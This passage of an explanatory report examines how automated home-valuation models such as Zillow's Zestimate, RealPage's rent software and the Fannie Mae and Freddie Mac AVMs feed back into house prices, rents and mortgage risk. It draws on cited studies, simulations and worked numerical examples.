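Malik and Manzoor measured the last step using 1,346 homes in three zip codes in the Pittsburgh area. Zillow's page for each home showed four or five "peers", which were recent sales of nearby homes of similar size. Sometimes a new sale joined the peer group of one home but not of a similar home nearby. When this raised the average price of a home's peers, the home's Zestimate rose by 66% to 83% as much. Malik and Manzoor also calculate that if one house sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes each rise by at least $2,000. Zillow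 has since changed its model, so these figures may be out of date, but the model still relies mainly on recent sales.

### How closely sellers and buyers follow the Zestimate

A high Zestimate and a high sale price often have the same cause, such as a large garden, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one influenced the other. To measure the Zestimate's effect on the price, researchers need a change in the Zestimate that has nothing to do with the house.

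Fu and colleagues used Zillow's upgrades to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019 to separate the Zestimate's effect on prices from changes in buyers' preferences. Each upgrade suddenly changed how much the Zestimate added for particular features. Buyers presumably didn't change their minds about those features in the same week, so any jump in prices that matched the upgrade probably came from the Zestimate. Fu and colleagues recorded Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, so they knew which estimates people had seen. Zillow's history charts don't show this, because Zillow recalculates them with its latest algorithm.

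When a home's Zestimate was 1% higher before listing, its asking price was 0.733% higher as a result. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%. The second estimate excludes Texas, where sellers don't have to disclose prices, so it uses only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh. It ranged from 0.054% to 0.181% in alternative versions of the analysis.

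Malik and Manzoor used the same three cities and the same kind of upgrade. After an upgrade, many homes had two Zestimates for the same past date, the one people saw at the time and the recalculated one. Malik and Manzoor treated the difference as an error in the Zestimate people saw. Homes whose visible Zestimate had been 7.1% too high on average sold for 2.2% more than similar homes whose Zestimate had been 7.1% too low. Dividing 2.2 by the 14.2-point gap gives a reliance of about 15%, so adding $10,000 to a Zestimate would add about $1,500 to the sale price. Reliance was about 10% for homes worth around $500,000 and 50% for those worth around $50,000.

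| Effect of a 1% higher Zestimate | Fu and colleagues | Malik and Manzoor |
|---|---|---|
| Asking price | 0.73% | 0.10% |
| Sale price, for a given asking price | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Sale price overall | At most about 0.8% | 0.15% |

The 0.8% is calculated from Fu and colleagues' results; they did not report it themselves. In their data, homes with a 1% higher asking price sold for 0.94% more. If that link were entirely causal, the higher asking price would add about 0.7% to the sale price and the revised Zestimate about 0.1%. The true total is probably lower, because features such as a good kitchen raise both the asking price and the sale price.

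The two studies agree about buyers but not about sellers. Part of the disagreement may arise because demand for some kinds of home changed during 2019 for reasons unrelated to Zillow. When Fu and colleagues kept only homes listed within about a month of an upgrade, which leaves less time for such changes, the effect on asking prices fell from 0.733% to 0.579%. That is still almost six times Malik and Manzoor's figure.

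Other evidence supports the view that published estimates affect sale prices, but does not confirm the size of the effect. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 homes sold between 2017 and 2019. According to Fu and colleagues, Yu found that a higher Zestimate raises the sale price, and that people rely on the estimate more when other information is harder to process.

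### How long an error lasts

The pass-through is the share of an error in one round of estimates that reappears in the next round. A round is the time it takes for sales to become data for new estimates. In Fu and colleagues' data, homes in Boston and Pittsburgh took a little over 70 days from listing to closing, so a round that depends on sale prices lasts at least ten weeks.

With a pass-through of 0.8, a single 1% error becomes 0.8% in the next round and 0.64% in the one after. If some outside cause adds a fresh 1% error every round, the total follows the rule

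error this round = 0.8 × error last round + 1%

| Round | Single error | Error added every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 1.80% |
| 4 | 0.51% | 2.95% |
| 7 | 0.26% | 3.95% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 4.94% |

A single error halves in about three rounds, or roughly seven months. A 1% error repeated every round accumulates toward 1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%. That limit is very sensitive to the pass-through and would double to 10% if the pass-through were 0.9 instead of 0.8.

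A pass-through of 0.8 is a pessimistic assumption because it uses the highest figure in the earlier table and assumes that new estimates fully follow recent prices. Malik and Manzoor's measurements imply a much weaker loop. If 15% of an error reaches sale prices and about 75% of the change in sale prices reaches the next estimates, the pass-through is 0.11. A 1% error repeated every round would then build to 1.12%.

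Averaging comparable sales cancels most of their independent error but none of the error they share. If 25 comparable sales have each inherited an 8% error, their average is typically off by 1.6% when the errors are independent and by 8% when they are the same.

Bargaining doesn't remove a shared error either. Malik and Manzoor give the example of a painting worth $100. People value it at between $80 and $120, and after talking to each other they trade at between $96 and $104. If everyone gives half weight to a published estimate of $110, their valuations are closer together, but both the valuations and the price center on $105.

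### Simulated and real disturbances

Fu and colleagues simulated the loop with 10,000 similar homes, each worth 100, with about five coming up for sale each week. After 20 quiet weeks, they raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Asking prices jumped by about 15% and sale prices by much less, and both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The effect of a one-week jump of 20% in sale prices disappeared after about 20 weeks. Random errors that averaged zero barely affected average prices, as the 25-home example suggests.

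The simulation probably understates the loop, because in it a higher asking price affects the sale price only through the revised Zestimate. In reality, a higher asking price often raises the sale price directly. Including this effect would make the disturbance last longer, but it would still fade as long as the pass-through stayed below 1.

Performative prediction is a general theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) summarizes the main result, which is that under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point where the predictions match the outcomes they cause. Stable predictions can still be inaccurate, as in the table above, where the repeated error settles at 5%.

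Fu and colleagues then looked for fading disturbances in real prices. Some homes were already for sale when the US government declared a national emergency in March 2020, so their asking prices couldn't have taken the news into account. The researchers compared the ratio of sale price to asking price for these homes with the usual ratio in the same zip code. After adjusting for the kinds of homes and neighborhoods involved, they treated the remaining difference as a temporary disturbance. They then followed later listings in zip codes where the disturbance had raised prices by more than 1%, and compared them with listings where it had lowered prices by more than 1%.

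| Homes listed in 2020 | Gap in asking prices | Gap in sale prices |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 2.3% | −2.7% |

Only the two gaps for May–June and the July–August gap in asking prices are statistically distinguishable from zero. If the loop made errors persist, the gaps should have lasted or grown, but they shrank within months. The pattern for Zestimates is less clear, because at the end of the year homes in the first group still had Zestimates about 4% higher before listing, with a wide margin of error.

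This is good evidence that local disturbances fade. It can't show whether citywide ones, such as errors from a turn in the market, do too, because the researchers compared homes within the same city and month. An error that raised prices across all of Pittsburgh would have affected both groups equally, so it would not have shown up in the comparison.

### An error rate that improves by itself

Malik and Manzoor are mainly concerned that the loop makes an algorithm look more accurate than it is. If buyers and sellers rely on the Zestimate, sale prices move toward it, so the error that Zillow measures against those prices falls even though the algorithm hasn't improved. People who see the lower error rate then have reason to rely on the Zestimate more.

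In their model, people weigh the algorithm's estimate against their own according to how accurate each appears:

reliance = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (measured error of the estimate)²]

Suppose that people value million-dollar homes to within about $10,000 on their own. Before publication, the platform measures its algorithm's error as $20,000, and the true error is about $18,700. After publication, the measured error shrinks by the same percentage that people rely on the estimate:

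| Stage | Reliance on the estimate | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0% | $20,000 |
| First round | 20% | $16,000 |
| Second round | 28% | $14,400 |
| Where it settles | 50% | $10,000 |

The true error is still at least $18,700, but the platform now reports an error not much more than half that size.

If the algorithm is better to begin with, the process doesn't stop at 50%. Let R be the square of the ratio between the algorithm's original measured error and people's own error, which is 4 in this example. Reliance can settle below 100% only where

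R × reliance × (1 − reliance) = 1

Reliance × (1 − reliance) is never more than a quarter, so there is no such point if R is below 4. People therefore end up relying completely on an algorithm whose original error is less than twice their own. Everyone then trades at the estimate, so the measured error is zero and sale prices no longer contain any information about what buyers like. In this model, more data and a better algorithm make that outcome more likely.

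Older surveys cited by Malik and Manzoor put the error in owners' and buyers' own valuations at between 5.3% and 16%. Zillow's 7.2% error for unlisted homes is less than twice even the lowest of these, so by the formula people should rely on the Zestimate completely, but measured reliance is only 15%. Malik and Manzoor account for the lower reliance by adding a factor for people who don't see the estimate or don't trust it. At 15% reliance, the model implies that Zillow's error for unlisted homes would be about 8.5% if nobody had seen the Zestimates, which is a noticeable distortion but far from a collapse. For the cheapest homes, where reliance may reach 50%, the true error could be twice the measured one.

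Malik and Manzoor expect overpricing in some small areas and underpricing in others, averaging out to zero, rather than a housing bubble. For example, mid-sized homes in one Austin neighborhood might stay 5% too expensive for one to three years, until sellers could no longer find buyers at the estimated price and stopped trusting the estimate. But the zero average follows partly from the model's assumption that the value of each home changes independently of the others, which rules out a fall in prices across a whole city.

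In the model, estimates save sellers time by settling disagreements quickly, but they make the final price less predictable. This matters little to a company selling hundreds of homes, because its gains and losses average out, but a cautious family selling its only home may be worse off than if the estimates didn't exist.

### A model in which every error raises prices

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues argue in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Their model splits a home's value into location and building. For example, a $400,000 house might consist of $100,000 for the location and $300,000 for the building.

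If a website undervalues the building on a $400,000 property by $20,000, it shows an estimate of $380,000. Buyers who visit see what the building is worth and pay $400,000. The software attributes the extra $20,000 to the location and raises its estimates for nearby houses. It never corrects the building's value, so the same thing happens at the next sale.

If a website values a $400,000 house at $420,000, the house sells for $420,000 because the seller won't accept less than the published figure. A neighbor who knows the house was worth $400,000 concludes that the market has risen and asks $20,000 more for her own. When her house sells at that price, the software raises its estimates for the whole area.

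Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million houses, each selling roughly every five and a half years. Prices kept rising, and they rose faster when the estimates had larger errors and when each sale affected a wider neighborhood. They suggest that this effect was a major cause of the recent surge in American house prices.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that every house sells for the higher of its published estimate and its informed value. If the estimates are right on average but have an error of 7%, this rule makes the average house sell for about 2.8% more than it is worth. Pass-through in the model is complete, so these gains never fade. If some houses sold below the estimate, as in Malik and Manzoor's model, the overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel out.

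Many houses sell below automated estimates, as the comparison between Fannie Mae's AVM and contract prices showed. The model also assumes a permanent seller's market and, as Silaghi and colleagues acknowledge, buyers who never run out of money. It fits a bidding war in a booming suburb much better than the whole country over many years. American house prices crashed soon after the Zestimate's launch in 2006, which would not have happened if estimates permanently kept prices from falling.

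*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) describes a more plausible source of repeated upward error. A house usually goes to the highest bidder, so its sale price reflects the most optimistic valuation. Suppose five buyers value a house at $400,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. The highest valuation will typically be about $423,000. An AVM trained on such sales will estimate the winning bid, not the typical valuation. That estimate is right for a seller who expects five bidders, but too high for one who will get a single offer.

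The loop would worsen this bias if buyers treated the estimate as a typical valuation and the most eager bid above it, since each round would add a new premium. Nobody appears to have measured whether buyers behave this way. The paper suggests that developers could reduce the bias by predicting the median of plausible sale prices, or by training the model to account for sellers accepting only offers that are high enough.

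### What buyers and sellers gain

Published estimates also help people, and the best evidence comes from Pittsburgh. In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of sellers' and buyers' decisions to 2019 data and used it to compare the market with and without Zestimates. The sample was 4,027 homes in 140 neighborhoods, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025). With Zestimates, sellers' profit was 4.36% higher on average, and buyers' surplus (what a home is worth to its buyer minus the price) was 5.94% higher.

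The gains come mostly from sellers being more patient. An owner who is unsure what her house is worth may accept the first reasonable offer. With a Zestimate as a guide, she can hold out for a buyer who really wants the house, and that buyer is also better off than one who settled for it.

People in poor neighborhoods gained more from Zestimates, even though theirs were less accurate, because they had been less certain about home values beforehand. Sellers' profit rose by 4.78% in poor neighborhoods and 4.21% in wealthy ones, while buyers' surplus rose by 9.09% and 7.26% respectively. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* reports slightly different figures and adds the middle group, where buyers gained only 3.2%. INFORMS reports that the total gain could be another 31% larger if Zestimates were as accurate in poor neighborhoods as in rich ones.

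Buyers still benefited from the Zestimate in 73% of the cases where it was too high, and sellers in 44% of the cases where it was too low.

These gains don't contradict the concerns about the feedback loop, because the study assumes that the Zestimate is right on average. Its model therefore leaves out errors shared by a whole city. It also leaves out bidding wars, where estimates and prices would be most likely to push each other up. The study provides convincing evidence of the value of information in an ordinary year, but little evidence about a year when all the estimates are 5% too high.

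### Rent recommendations

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It has its own feedback loop, because the rents landlords charge become data for later recommendations. Only landlords, who want higher rents, see these recommendations. Both sides of a home sale can see a Zestimate, and a buyer who thinks it is too high can point to other evidence or walk away. If most of the large buildings in an area follow RealPage's recommendations, tenants have fewer cheaper places to go.

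The US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that it had helped competing landlords to coordinate. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software included features designed to limit rent decreases and align pricing among competitors. A limit on decreases resembles the rule in Silaghi and colleagues' model, since errors that raise rents take full effect while errors that lower them don't. The rule is an unrealistic assumption about home sales, but rent software can be deliberately set to work in a similar way.

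In November 2025 the two sides announced a settlement, which Rico (2025) reports included no damages or admission of wrongdoing. A judge approved it in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes two main restrictions: RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential information when it recommends rents, and it must stop training its models on active leases. The second restriction should slow the loop, because a recommended rent can't become training data until the lease has ended. According to ProPublica, RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that restrict rent decreases, under the supervision of a court-appointed monitor.

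Two landlords in the same case, Greystar and LivCor, also settled. A judge approved Greystar's agreement in March 2026 (Fowler (2026), in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and LivCor's followed by the start of July (Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026)). Because the government's case against RealPage ended without a trial, the court did not rule on how much the software had raised rents. The legal theory also wouldn't transfer easily to home values. The complaint concerned competitors sharing private data, while a Zestimate relies largely on listings and public records, and home sellers don't coordinate through it.

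### Hiding some of the estimates

Fu and colleagues simulated a simple safeguard in which the website hides any Zestimate that differs from the asking price by more than 20% of the home's value. This greatly reduced the effect on sale prices and brought asking prices back to normal sooner. Zillow already does something similar. However, the safeguard can miss errors that have already influenced asking prices, because sellers partly copy the Zestimate and so narrow the gap between the two.

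Silaghi and colleagues propose publishing estimates only for homes whose owners opt in. In their simulation, prices rose much more slowly when only 1% of owners opted in. But the policy works only on overestimates, so they expect it to remove at most half of the effect. Owners with flattering estimates would also be the most likely to opt in, so the published estimates would tend to be too high. Most people would lose the benefits that the Pittsburgh study found, including people in poor neighborhoods, who gained the most.

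Malik and Manzoor suggest that a platform could hide its estimates for some homes and train its algorithm only on the sales of those homes, which the estimates couldn't have influenced directly. According to their analysis, owners wouldn't volunteer to have their estimates hidden, because each seller benefits from seeing an estimate of her own home and would prefer everyone else's to be hidden so that hers is more accurate. Platforms also have little reason to hide estimates, because a low published error rate attracts visitors and advertisers.

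Zillow might be able to measure the problem by hiding its estimates for a small random sample of homes, even one too small to train on. If it hid the estimates for 5% of homes, about 17,000 of those homes would sell in a typical month at the current pace of about 4 million sales a year. With an 11% spread in the errors on individual homes, the average error for that group would be accurate to about 0.1%, so Zillow could detect even a small nationwide rise in prices caused by publishing estimates.

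Local effects would be much harder to detect. A county with 1,000 sales a month would have only 50 sales of homes with hidden estimates, and their average price would be accurate to about 1.6%, so detecting a 1% effect would take roughly a year of data. The test would also understate the true effect, because an owner who can't see an estimate for her own house can still look up the estimate for the house next door.

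## How valuation errors could spread through mortgage lending

Most of the money for home purchases comes from mortgage lenders, which decide how much to lend partly from an estimate of the home's value. If many estimates are too high at once, buyers can borrow more, prices may rise, and the higher prices then enter the data for the next estimates. Economists call this the collateral channel, because the home is the collateral for the loan. An iBuyer's pricing errors mostly hurt its own shareholders, but losses on bad mortgages can spread to the lender's creditors.

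### One overvalued home

The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan amount divided by the value of the home. Lenders set limits on it, and borrowers with an LTV above 80% generally have to buy mortgage insurance, pay a higher interest rate, or both (Diop, Yavas and Zhu, 2021, *Appraisal Inflation and Private Mortgage Securitization*).

Suppose an owner refinances a house that is really worth $400,000, and borrows the full 80% of its estimated value.

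| | Correct estimate | Estimate 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | $400,000 | $440,000 |
| Loan | $320,000 | $352,000 |
| LTV on paper | 80% | 80% |
| True LTV | 80% | 88% |
| Owner's cash from a sale after prices fall 10% | $18,400 | −$13,600 |

The last row assumes that selling costs 6% of the price and ignores any debt repaid in the meantime. Suppose the owner loses her job after the price falls. If her loan was based on the correct estimate, she can sell the house, repay the loan and keep some money. If it was based on the high estimate, she would need another $13,600 to repay the loan after selling, so she may default. If the lender then forecloses and recovers 90% of the $360,000 price, it loses $28,000. It also has no mortgage insurance to cover the loss, because the LTV calculated from the high estimate was only 80%.

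### A pool of loans when prices fall

Suppose a lender has made 10,000 such loans, and 500 borrowers default. The table compares a pool with correct estimates, a pool in which half the estimates are 10% too high and half 10% too low, and a pool in which every estimate is 10% too high.

| Fall in prices | Correct estimates | Half too high, half too low | All too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
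| 10% | $0 | $7 million | $14 million |
| 20% | $16 million | $16 million | $32 million |
| 30% | $34 million | $34 million | $50 million |

Independent errors cancel less well for a lender than for a company that buys houses. An iBuyer gains on the houses it undervalues, but a lender whose loan is unusually safe only gets its money back. The lender with mixed errors therefore loses $7 million after a 10% fall in house prices, even though its estimates are right on average. After larger falls, nearly every defaulted loan loses money, so the errors do cancel.

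The table understates the harm from the common error because it assumes 500 defaults in every pool. After a 10% fall, owners whose homes were valued correctly could sell and repay their loans, so few of them would need to default. Even so, the worst loss in the table is only 1.4% of the $3.5 billion lent. Whether a loss of that size causes wider trouble depends on how much of its own money the lender has.

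### From larger loans to higher prices

A high estimate does limited damage in purchase loans, because lenders base the loan on the lower of the estimate and the price, as Diop and colleagues explain. It matters only when the buyer has also agreed to pay too much.

Suppose a bidding war takes a $400,000 house to $440,000. If the estimate is correct, an 80% loan is $320,000 and the buyer needs $120,000 in cash. If the estimate is also $440,000, she needs only $88,000. More buyers can afford that, so the sale is more likely to close, and it then becomes a $440,000 comparable sale for the house next door.

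A refinance has no sale price to limit the loan. The owner in the earlier example could borrow an extra $32,000, enough for a 20% down payment on $160,000 of property, though most owners would spend some of it on other things.

The loop also runs in reverse. When estimates fall, owners can borrow less and some can't refinance at all. Fewer buyers can match earlier prices, so sale prices drop, which lowers the estimates further.

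How far a valuation error spreads depends on how much it increases lending and how much the extra lending raises prices. Suppose a 10% overestimate raises the average loan by 5%, because many people borrow less than the limit, and 5% more lending raises prices by 1%. Only a tenth of the error then carries into the next round of valuations, so it soon dies out. For the error to sustain itself, every 1% of extra lending would have to raise prices by 2%. That seems unlikely unless lenders are also relaxing their other standards and buyers expect prices to keep rising, as many did before 2007.

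### Mortgages without an appraisal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac let some borrowers skip the appraisal, a policy usually called an appraisal waiver. Fannie Mae's *No Appraisal Required* now calls it "value acceptance", which is a more accurate name, since the company accepts a value that the lender supplies. Karamon and McManus (2024), in *Lowering Credit Risk*, describe how it works at Freddie Mac, where both of them do research:

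1. The lender submits the contract price for a purchase, or its own estimate of the home's value for a refinance.
2. Freddie Mac's models check that figure against listing data, public records and past values.
3. If the loan qualifies, the lender can accept the offer and make the loan without an appraisal.
4. The lender is then no longer responsible to Freddie Mac for the home's value, condition or marketability.

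The last step moves the risk of a wrong value from thousands of lenders to one company. A lender that knows a house is overvalued also has less to lose by not reporting it, though Fannie Mae requires an appraisal if the lender knows of something that makes the property ineligible.

This procedure can also produce a kind of adverse selection. Suppose lenders submit values that are 10% too high, and the company accepts any value at or below its AVM's estimate. If the AVM's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 7%, about 8% of the inflated values will pass. If a shared upward error raises all the estimates by 5%, about 24% will pass. The real criteria are stricter and partly unpublished, but a modest shared error could still let through many more inflated values.

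Fannie Mae began offering appraisal waivers in December 2016 and Freddie Mac in June 2017, according to *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), a paper on AI in appraisal. Freddie Mac first limited waivers to single-unit homes with loans of up to 80% of the home's value, and excluded refinances in which the owner takes out cash. It added condominiums in 2018. In March 2020 it added cash-out refinances with loans of up to 70% of the home's value, and raised the limit for other refinances to 90%.

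The largest recent change took effect in early 2025, when the maximum LTV for a home purchase without an appraisal rose from 80% to 90%. The limit rose to 97% for loans with an inspection-based waiver, in which a trained person visits and records facts about the home but doesn't value it. FHFA said the change would save buyers money and time, and would particularly help first-time and lower-income buyers. The National Association of Realtors (NAR, 2024) asked the agency to halt the expansion until it had done more analysis and consulted the public.

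A high LTV leaves little room for error:

| LTV on paper | True LTV if the home is overvalued by 10% | Fall in prices that wipes out the owner's equity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 97% | 107% | Already gone |

Mortgage insurers take some of the loss on loans for more than 80% of a home's value. But they insure many such loans across the country, so a shared valuation error would affect them on all of those loans at once.

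### How many loans skip the appraisal

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, tracks waivers at both companies. The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae's $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) reports AEI's figures for March 2026, and its *Appraisal Insights* (2026) reports AEI's figures for purchases in February.

| Share of loans with a waiver | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
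|---|---|---|
| All loans, March | 32% | 25% |
| Refinances without cash taken out, March | 52% | 48% |
| Purchases, February | 19.9% | 11.4% |

Together, the companies waived the appraisal on 28% of their loans in March, and another few percent had an inspection-based alternative. Most of the rest had a traditional appraisal, so the two AVMs provide the home value for a large minority of new loans. They still cover far more homes than any iBuyer's software ever did.

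The 28% share can change quickly. It was nearly 50% at the peak of the refinancing boom in 2021, and Freddie Mac's share fell from almost 40% in the third quarter of 2020 to 8.4% in the second quarter of 2023. Refinancing picks up when interest rates fall, which often happens as the economy weakens. Lenders could therefore rely most on AVMs just before house prices fall.

In 2018 the FHFA's inspector general judged the risk from appraisal waivers to be minimal because only a small portion of loans were eligible, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inspector General Says GSE Appraisal Waiver Program Poses Little Risk* (2018). That reason no longer holds. *The Architecture of Trust* quotes an estimate that 94.7% of loans made over five years would have been eligible under the new inspection-based policy, though actual use is still much lower.

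### Defaults on loans without an appraisal

Karamon and McManus studied Freddie Mac loans made between May 2017 and June 2023, comparing 3.26 million that had appraisal waivers with 2.28 million that met the waiver program's basic requirements but had appraisals. By the end of 2023, 1.09% of the loans with waivers had been at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 1.66% of those with appraisals.

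Much of that gap exists because borrowers with waivers were safer. They had slightly higher credit scores and lower debts relative to income, and 87% were refinancing, compared with 55% of the others. After adjusting for such differences, Karamon and McManus found that loans with waivers had an 8.9% lower rate of serious delinquency. After also excluding borrowers who had paused payments under a pandemic relief program, they found that the rate was 13.9% lower.

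Freddie Mac also uses unpublished criteria to decide which loans get a waiver, so the adjusted comparison may still favor those loans. In a footnote, Karamon and McManus report a test designed to remove this selection. The estimated benefit fell by about 60% and was too imprecise to rule out no benefit. The results are good evidence that Freddie Mac can pick loans that don't need an appraisal, but weak evidence that skipping the appraisal lowers defaults.

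This evidence can't show what would happen in a crash, because national house prices rose strongly over the period. An owner who can't pay but has plenty of equity can sell instead of defaulting, which hides the effect of an overvaluation. If Freddie Mac's AVM had overvalued every home by 5% in 2019, the price rises of the next two years would have hidden the mistake.

Appraisals are a low standard for comparison, however. *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints* (Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao, 2013) found that appraisals for refinancing were more than 5% too high on average. The bias was larger for borrowers with high LTVs and for loans arranged by brokers. Calem and colleagues found appraisals less informative than AVMs for measuring default risk. An Urban Institute study, reported in Mortgage News Daily's *Once Considered Inferior, Automated Appraisals Are Helping Stem Default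 Risk*, found that cash-out refinances defaulted most and purchase loans least. Inflated appraisals would produce roughly this pattern, since a refinance has no sale price to check them against, but people who need cash may also be riskier borrowers.

The evidence favors carefully limited appraisal waivers in ordinary years. Appraisers' upward bias is itself an error shared across many valuations, and an automated valuation model can't skew its estimate toward the value a borrower needs if that value isn't among its inputs.

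### The new appraisal data

On 2 November 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made a new format for appraisal reports, the Uniform Appraisal Dataset (UAD) 3.6, compulsory. The old forms had fixed boxes, and appraisers often put anything unusual in written comments. The new report adapts to the property and records such details in a standard way, according to the home builders' association (NAHB, 2026). Lenders that weren't ready could ask for an exception through a process described in *Not ready for UAD 3.6 by Nov. 2?* (Finkelstein, 2026).

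Standard data should make AVMs better at valuing individual homes, since software reads coded fields more reliably than comments. Data on a home's condition would fill one of the largest gaps in public records. But appraisers often disagree about condition, and if both companies train their models on the same fields, their errors could become more alike.

The change may also increase the use of waivers. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that lenders feared the mandate would shrink an aging pool of appraisers. Some planned to rely on waivers to avoid the higher fees and delays they saw in 2022. This would partly undermine the new data, because a home without an appraisal gets no new report. The companies already tend to grant waivers for homes in their databases, so as waivers increase, more values will depend on older descriptions.

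### The federal rule on AVMs

The federal quality-control rule for AVMs is still in force. It covers decisions to waive an appraisal, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have to follow it when they accept a value. Representative Andrew Clyde introduced a resolution in February 2025 to cancel the Federal Reserve's part of the rule, but the resolution has not advanced since, according to the unofficial tracking site congress.wiki.

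Other policy is moving toward wider use of AVMs. In March 2026 President Trump ordered regulators to consider expanding alternative valuation models, including AI valuation (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks*, 2026). In August, banking groups asked regulators to raise the limit below which banks can skip an appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000, and to increase it each year as house prices rise, according to the community bankers' association's summary of the letter (ICBA, 2026). Appraisers' groups replied that regulators should first have evidence that fewer appraisals wouldn't create unacceptable risks. Appraisers lose work when the limit goes up, but their request for evidence is reasonable.

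The rule doesn't require anyone to measure how correlated different models' errors are, so a lender can pass by testing a random sample of its own estimates against sale prices. If every lender did so in a calm year, they could all report good results and still be exposed to the same fall in prices.

FHFA is in the best position to measure the correlation, because it regulates both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It could give both AVMs the same sample of homes each month and compare their average errors once the homes had sold. This would cost little and reveal no trade secrets. Deciding what to do if the errors moved together would be harder, since forcing one company to use a worse model for variety would hurt its borrowers.

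### What turned shared errors into a crisis in 2007 and 2008

Inflated appraisals were common before the 2008 financial crisis. Diop and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of appraisals in that period were at least 5% above an automated valuation model's estimate. Human appraisers made these errors, which became dangerous because of how the financial system handled the loans.

Lenders could sell loans on overvalued homes to investors. Diop and colleagues studied refinance loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, which lenders either kept or sold to issuers of private mortgage securities. They estimated each home's value from its next sale price, adjusted for local price changes. Among loans with LTVs at important limits such as 80%, appraisals were inflated by about 3 percentage points more on the loans that lenders sold than on those they kept. The sold loans were also more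 likely to default, but they did not carry higher interest rates to compensate investors for the risk. Unlike the lenders, the investors had not seen the appraisal reports.

Investors bought these securities with a lot of borrowed money. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of mortgage securities, funded by $96 million of debt and $4 million of its own money, or capital. Its assets are 25 times its capital. If the securities fall by 2%, the firm has $98 million of assets and $2 million of capital, and the ratio rises to 49. To get back to 25, it has to sell $48 million of securities, almost half of what it owns, and repay debt with the proceeds. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had a ratio above 25 before it went bankrupt in September 2008.

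Those sales lowered market prices, because many firms owned similar securities and had to sell at the same time. The lower prices reduced the capital of firms that hadn't sold yet. Much of the borrowing was short-term, so lenders could demand repayment within days. Homeowners faced a slower version of the same problem. Many had planned to refinance before the interest rates on their loans rose, but once home prices fell, they owed too much to do so.

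Risk models had also treated mortgages in different places as largely independent. Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and an investor buys a security that loses money only if more than 10 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1%. Now suppose one year in ten is a housing slump. Each mortgage has a 23% chance of default in a slump and a 3% chance otherwise, which still averages 5%. The investor now loses money whenever there is a slump, so the chance of a loss is about 10%.

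A larger pool widens the gap between the modeled risk and the true risk. With 1,000 mortgages and a limit of 100 defaults, the chance of a loss is practically zero under the independent model, while the true chance is still 10%. People who relied on such models saw diversification increasing and had no reason to hold more capital. Regulators took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the week before Lehman failed.

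### Whether today's AVMs could cause the same damage

Most borrowers with waivers have low debt relative to their homes' value. In the Freddie Mac data, the average LTV on these loans was 64%. If the AVM had overvalued every home by 10%, the average true LTV would have been about 71%, and prices would have had to fall by 29% before the average borrower owed more than the home was worth.

The link between value and lending is also weakest where lenders use waivers most, in refinances that only lower the interest rate. These owners borrow roughly what they already owe, whatever the estimate is. Overvaluing their homes makes the loans look safer than they are but adds almost nothing to their debt, so it doesn't push up house prices. Cash-out refinances do add debt, but waivers for them are limited to loans of at most 70% of the home's estimated value, which leaves a large cushion.

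Forced selling is also less of a threat than in 2008. A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage doesn't have to repay early when the home's value drops. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee the securities they issue, and investors generally expect the government to stand behind them, so a rise in defaults is less likely to set off a rush to sell them. Taxpayers would bear the cost instead. iBuyers sell quickly when they are in trouble, but they are too small to matter nationally.

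Valuation errors could spread quickly through home equity lines of credit. Lenders can freeze these lines when a home loses value, and an automated valuation model lets them check every home in a portfolio overnight. If several lenders' models lowered their estimates because of the same few distressed sales, many households could lose access to credit in the same month. They would probably cut their spending, and some would have to sell. The amounts are much smaller than in first mortgages, but this is the clearest way that shared software could make lenders act together faster than they did when they relied on appraisers.

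The correlation assumption is the hardest to judge from outside. Since 2008 regulators have required large banks to test themselves against a nationwide fall in house prices, so those banks can no longer treat regions as independent, as earlier models did. But a test that starts from recorded home values inherits their errors. If every value is 10% too high, a 30% fall in true prices leaves homes worth about 36% less than their recorded values. And without a published comparison of the two companies' AVMs, outsiders can't tell whether owning loans from both diversifies the valuation risk.

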